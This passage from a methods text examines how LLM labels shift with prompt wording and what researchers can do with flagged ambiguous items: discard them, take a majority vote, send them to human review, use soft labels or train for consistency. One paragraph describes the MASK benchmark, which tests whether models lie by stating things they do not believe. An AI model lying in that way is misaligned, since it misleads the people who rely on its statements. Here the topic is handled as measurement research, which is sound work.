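| GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.7% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.8% | 15.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.4% | 18.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.6% | 17.3% |

Six of the seven models gave significantly less consistent labels across rewordings of the question on texts that people disagreed about, both here and in the seven studies with lower human agreement. The exception was Mistral 7B, the oldest model, whose labels were about equally inconsistent on all texts. Flags from a weak model may therefore be of little help in finding ambiguous texts.

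Judging by their agreement rates, the three human coders disagreed on about 19% of the texts in these seven studies. For GPT-OSS, those texts account for about half of all the disagreement between prompts. The other half fell on texts that all three coders labelled the same way, where the model is more likely to be wrong. If flags in other projects follow the same pattern, a flagged set will contain many ambiguous texts and many model errors.

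Some of the 64 prompts leave out the rules or the definition, so a label may change because the model has less information, not just because the wording is different. Still, label changes across prompts were a more dependable sign of human disagreement than changes across repeats of the same prompt. When the team ran one prompt ten times with random variation, labels changed significantly more often on the divisive texts for only three of the seven models.

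### Why an item may have no single correct label

The coders disagreed on whether several texts were moral rhetoric, including one that compares the health system to a high-wire act from which families might fall. The comparison is a way of blaming someone for putting families in danger, which sounds moral, but it doesn't mention right, wrong or duty. Both answers are defensible until the codebook is clear on whether blame alone counts as moral rhetoric.

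Sometimes the text doesn't contain enough information to settle the label. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) gives the example of a person who gets home at 2 a.m. and runs into their partner. The emotion could be joy or surprise. No codebook can recover what the person felt, although a rule could tell annotators which label to prefer.

Better rules can remove much of the ambiguity. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote their codebook for one study, in which coders and models judged whether advice to US presidents during Cold War crises was about an adversary's domestic politics. They added clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance on mixed cases. Chance-corrected agreement among the three coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the coders, but Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B agreed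 less, perhaps because the longer instructions were too complex for them.

A labeling rule can be too mechanical. Counting a post as offensive only if it contains a word from a fixed list would produce almost perfect agreement, but it would miss most insults and catch some friendly banter. Nakamura and colleagues describe this as a tension between reliability and validity, because a more mechanical rule is easier to repeat but may have less to do with the concept. Some disagreement is unavoidable when measuring something that requires judgment.

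### Do people change their answers too?

If rewording the instructions also changes people's labels, there is less reason to attribute such changes to a flaw in the model. Li, Papay and Klinger tested this with two tasks, rating how offensive a text is and naming the emotion in it. Ten people labelled each item under each of five prompts, with different people for each prompt. Five open models gave 100 answers per item and prompt.

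The team measured how far each changed prompt shifted the distribution of answers. The average shift was larger for people (0.33) than for models (0.22), probably because ten answers vary more by chance than 100 do. The difference in consistency is more revealing, since the shift was nearly the same for people whatever the change (standard deviation 0.04) but depended heavily on the change for models (0.16). Replacing the set of labels affected both people and models. Typing errors and a reversed order of labels generally affected models more, although reversing the order also significantly affected people's ratings of offensiveness.

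*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for grading. Five models graded answers, dialogues and other texts under five wordings of the same instructions. Ten experienced annotators graded 650 items under the same wordings. The table gives agreement as Fleiss' kappa, the chance-corrected measure introduced earlier.

| Who graded | Instructions | Fleiss' kappa |
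|---|---|---|
| Models | Identical each time | 0.89 |
| People | Reworded | 0.80 |
| Models | Reworded | 0.40 |

The figure of 0.40 comes from the paper's results table, but the text gives 0.24. The human figure of 0.80 is also uncertain because the team rescaled it to run from 0 to 1 without explaining how. If the original scale ran from −1 to 1, 0.80 corresponds to an ordinary kappa of 0.60. In any case, people were more consistent than the models.

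The models answered more consistently when they judged whether an answer followed from the supplied evidence (kappa 0.69) than when they judged the overall quality of a dialogue (kappa 0.26). Wording can affect the answer more when the question is vague. But ambiguity probably doesn't explain most of the flags in grading work, because people changed their grades less when given the same vague questions.

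### Discarding flagged items from training data

The easiest response is to delete the flagged data points. This makes most sense for training data, where a developer can generate more examples and no single one matters. The best evidence for deletion comes from filters that ask a question in one fixed wording and compare repeated answers, or answers from several models. This evidence supports filtering by agreement in general, but only indirectly supports filtering by agreement across different wordings.

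Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *CoT-Self-Instruct*, had a small model write 5,000 reasoning problems, each with an answer. They tried two filters. In one, the model solved each problem several times, and the team dropped the problem if fewer than half of the attempts agreed on an answer. Otherwise, the most common answer became the label. The other filter kept a problem only if the most common answer matched the one the model had given when it wrote the problem. The team then trained another small model on the remaining problems and tested it on three sets of mathematics problems and one set of science questions.

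| Filter | Problems kept | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 53.0% |
| At least half of the votes agree | 4,034 | 55.1% |
| Most common answer matches the original | 2,926 | 57.2% |

The stricter filter removed 41% of the problems and still gave the best result. Even 893 filtered problems gave a score of 54.2%, slightly higher than the score from all 5,000 unfiltered ones. The gain was 10 percentage points on one of the mathematics competitions but only 1 on the science questions.

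Filtering made much less difference in *WildSci* (Liu, Nathani and colleagues, 2026). The team had models write multiple-choice questions from research papers, then had two models vote four times each on every question, with the option of declaring it unanswerable. They sorted the questions by how well the votes matched the original answer and trained a small model on different groups. Its average score on three science benchmarks rose from 24.5% to 31.8% with questions where every vote matched the original answer, and to 30.7% with those where only a majority did. Training on both groups plus questions where the majority contradicted the original answer gave 31.0%.

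Both teams used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model whenever its answer matches the label, so the training method doesn't explain why their results differ. Perhaps the discarded problems in *CoT-Self-Instruct* contained more wrong answers. A developer with the resources should train one model on filtered data and one on unfiltered data before deciding that the filter is worth using.

*SAGE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared an agreement filter with a fact-checking filter for synthetic medical questions. The agreement filter, which was the main method, kept a question if the most common of three new answers matched the original answer. The fact-checking filter used a small model to check each item against entries from a medical dictionary and remove those that contradicted them. Models trained on the resulting data scored an average of 68.1% with the agreement filter and 64.5%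 with the fact-checking filter.

This doesn't show that voting is a better filter than fact-checking. The paper describes the winning version as combining agreement filtering with a way of writing questions from dictionary definitions, so the versions compared may differ in more than the filter. More than half of the gap also comes from one of the five tests, where the scores were 80.8% and 70.8%. The paper warns that errors the model makes consistently can pass the filter.

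### What discarding does to the data that remain

Flagged items are not a random sample, so removing them changes the makeup of the data set. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 football posts are offensive and, for simplicity, that every post has one correct label. Offensive posts are flagged more often because many of them depend on irony or slang.

| | All posts | Kept | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,000 | 880 | 120 |
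| Offensive posts | 200 | 130 | 70 |
| Share that is offensive | 20% | 15% | 58% |
| Correct model labels | 916 | 844 | 72 |
| Accuracy | 91.6% | 95.9% | 60% |

If the researcher deletes the flagged posts, the share of offensive posts falls from 20% to 15%. Estimates of how common offensive posts are will be too low if they use the remaining data. A classifier's training data will contain too few offensive examples, especially subtle ones. Giving each remaining offensive post more weight in training would restore the 20%, but it wouldn't replace the lost examples of irony and slang.

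The 95.9% accuracy figure is misleading too. It applies only to the labels that remain, so it overstates how accurately the model will label next week's football posts, which will include hard ones.

Deleting flagged posts does the most damage in a test set. Suppose two new classifiers are both right on 96% of the kept posts, but one is right on 80% of the flagged posts and the other on only 50%. Over all 1,000 posts, their accuracy would be about 94% and 90%. On the filtered test set, both would score 96%, because the researcher has deleted the posts on which their accuracy differs.

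In *WildSci*, Liu, Nathani and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate 500 questions on which the votes were unanimous and 500 on which no answer won more than half of the votes. It rated 3.4% of the unanimous questions as unanswerable, compared with 28.8% of those without a majority. It also judged that 41% of the unanimous questions and 71% of the others needed specialist university knowledge. Discarding the questions without a majority would therefore remove many broken ones, but most of those removed would be sound and difficult.

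A filter can also favour short texts. *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for detecting false claims in model-written answers. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 labelled every claim in 6,448 answers as correct or incorrect, and the team kept only the 4,873 answers on which the two models agreed about every claim. This removed 24% of the answers but 39% of the claims. The discarded answers contained about 8.5 claims on average, twice as many as the kept ones, because one disagreement was enough to remove an answer and longer answers had more claims to disagree about.

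Dentan and colleagues at first allowed a "neutral" label for ambiguous or irrelevant claims. They dropped it because it caused most of the disagreements, and relied on the filter to remove the ambiguous claims. That suits a benchmark that needs clear cases, but accuracy on such a benchmark is weak evidence of accuracy on unclear cases.

One of Subasic and colleagues' results looks inflated. They combined each item's five grades in several ways and correlated the results with human scores on three data sets. The best method used the most common grade only where more than half of the five agreed, and gave correlations of 0.63, 0.62 and 0.55. But on rating scales, only about 59% of cases reached that level of agreement, and the team seems to have left the rest out of the calculation. When they used the average grade for those items, the correlations fell to 0.61, 0.51 and 0.52. On two of the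 three data sets, this was worse than averaging all five grades for every item.

### Replacing the label with the majority answer

Keeping the most common label loses no data and takes no further work, but the flagged labels stay less reliable than the others. In the football table, the most common label would be right for only 72 of the 120 flagged posts.

*WildSci* gives a rough idea of the difference in practice. Two stronger models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, answered 500 questions from each of the two best groups. Their answers matched 95% and 96% of the unanimous labels, but only 79% and 80% of the labels chosen by a mere majority. These majority labels also agreed with the original answer, so majority labels without that agreement would probably match less often.

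Not every mismatch is a wrong label. On the majority group, the two Gemini models agreed with each other only 81% of the time, so they disagreed with the labels barely more often than with each other. Some of these questions are probably too hard for all the models, and others may be ambiguous.

A majority vote can also hide a reasonable minority view. When Nakamura and colleagues took the majority label from their 13 models, its chance-corrected agreement with individual coders was 0.07 higher than a typical single model's. Combining the human coders' labels by vote gave a similar gain of 0.08. But they point out that the vote may have overruled a defensible reading. If a researcher uses majority labels, recording the agreement share next to each one is easy and lets later users decide for themselves.

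### Sending flagged items to people

Of the responses discussed here, only human review can separate errors from ambiguous cases. It is most useful if reviewers can choose between three verdicts: the correct label is clear, the text supports more than one label, or the codebook doesn't cover the case. As in the audit, reviewers shouldn't see the model's answers before they decide. The earlier experiment with ChatGPT showed that sending people the items with the most disagreement usually uses their time better than sending them a random selection.

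One reviewer may not be enough. In the seven studies with higher human agreement, models matched a given coder on 89% of the texts on which the other two coders agreed, but only 66% of those on which they disagreed. When people disagree about a text, its label depends partly on who reviews it. With two reviewers, the researcher can at least see when this happens.

Cheap reviewers are a poor choice for flagged items. Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowdworkers, who agreed with the three coders less than the recent models did. The crowdworkers disagreed with one another most on the texts that divided the models, and those are the texts a researcher would send them for review.

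Reviewing 120 posts twice takes 240 judgments. Dentan and colleagues' annotators checked about 350 claims an hour, and at that speed the review would take about 40 minutes. Difficult posts will take longer, but the time needed is modest for a data set of this size. With a million posts and the same flag rate, the review would take 240,000 judgments, and the researcher would have to review only a sample.

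Reviewing even a sample is useful if it improves the codebook. Nakamura and colleagues recommend that people first code a small random sample, to learn how often the rules fail, and then review the texts on which models disagree, to learn why. If 30 of the 120 flagged posts are jokes about players' weight, one new sentence in the codebook may resolve all of them. The researcher then has to label the whole data set again, including the unflagged posts, because the new rule may change their labels too. This is a good reason to run the check on a pilot sample first.

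### Keeping the disagreement

When a post is truly ambiguous, choosing one label adds false precision. The researcher can store the spread of answers instead. If five of seven wordings produced "offensive", the label becomes 5/7 offensive and 2/7 inoffensive, which is known as a soft label. Classifiers usually learn by reducing the loss

$$-\sum_a q_a \ln p_a$$

where $q_a$ is the share of label $a$ in the data and $p_a$ is the probability that the classifier gives it. The loss is smallest when the two match. An ordinary label sets $q$ to 1 for "offensive" and pushes the classifier towards complete certainty, whereas the soft label pushes it towards 71%.

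However, the 71% describes the model and the chosen wordings, not the share of people who would find the post offensive. As shown earlier, heavier rewording spreads the answers out more, so the researcher could change the soft label without changing the post. The spread can fairly represent human opinion only if it resembles the spread among people, and checking this requires several human labels for each post in a sample. Li, Papay and Klinger found that models' answers were generally closer to people's when both had the same instructions, so the people labelling the sample should get the same wordings as the model.

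Some evidence suggests that the spread of grades on a rating scale contains useful information. In Subasic and colleagues' three data sets, the average of the five grades, which partly reflects the minority grades, correlated better with human scores (0.54 to 0.55) than the most common grade did (0.44 to 0.47).

A researcher who only needs a total can leave the ambiguous posts unlabelled. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if post $i$ is offensive and 0 if it isn't, and let $A_i$ be 1 if the post is ambiguous. Nakamura and colleagues show that the share of offensive posts, $\theta$, must lie between

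$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (1-A_i)Y_i \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[(1-A_i)Y_i + A_i\big]$$

The lower limit is the share of offensive posts when every ambiguous post is counted as inoffensive, and the upper limit is the share when they are all counted as offensive. If the model labels 130 of the 880 unflagged posts offensive, and the 120 flagged posts are exactly the ambiguous ones, the share is between 13% and 25% of all 1,000 posts, assuming the labels of the unambiguous posts are correct.

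The flagged posts won't be exactly the ambiguous ones, so someone has to judge a random sample. Suppose a reviewer reads 200 of the 1,000 posts and finds 30 ambiguous ones, while the check flagged only 24 of the 200. The difference is 3% of the sample, so the estimated share of ambiguous posts rises from 12% to 15%, and the range becomes 15 percentage points wide. Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement between models as the flag, but the correction works with any flag. They advise treating doubtful posts as ambiguous, because missing an ambiguous post makes the range too narrow, while wrongly counting a clear one only makes it wider. If a large share of the data is ambiguous, the range may be too wide to be useful.

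For some purposes, contradictory answers are a useful result. The MASK benchmark (2025) tests whether models lie, meaning that they state something they don't believe. It first uses neutral questions to find out what a model believes when it isn't under pressure to say otherwise. If the answers conflict, MASK treats the model as having no settled belief and doesn't count a false statement on that subject as a lie. A majority vote would be a mistake here, because it would credit the model with a belief it may not hold. A label check can similarly add a "no settled answer" category, which keeps the item in the data set without guessing its label.

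### Training the model to agree with itself

Developers can also treat contradictions as a fault in the model and train it to stop producing them. Flip-Flop Consistency, a method from 2025, does this without gold labels. It finds the most common answer across several versions of a prompt and trains the model to give that answer to all of them. Its developers report that agreement and F1 both rose on average, so the majority answer was presumably a good enough target in their data.

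This training is risky because it raises agreement whether the majority label is right or wrong. In the football example, the majority label is right for 72 of the 120 flagged posts and wrong for 48. If the training worked perfectly and changed nothing else, the model would give the majority label under every wording. No post would be flagged, and the number of wrong labels among unanimous posts would rise from 36 of 880 to 84 of 1,000. The majority labels would still be 91.6% accurate, but the check could no longer find any of the errors. Anyone who trains a model this way should therefore run the check before training, keep its flags, and measure the effect on gold labels not used in the training.
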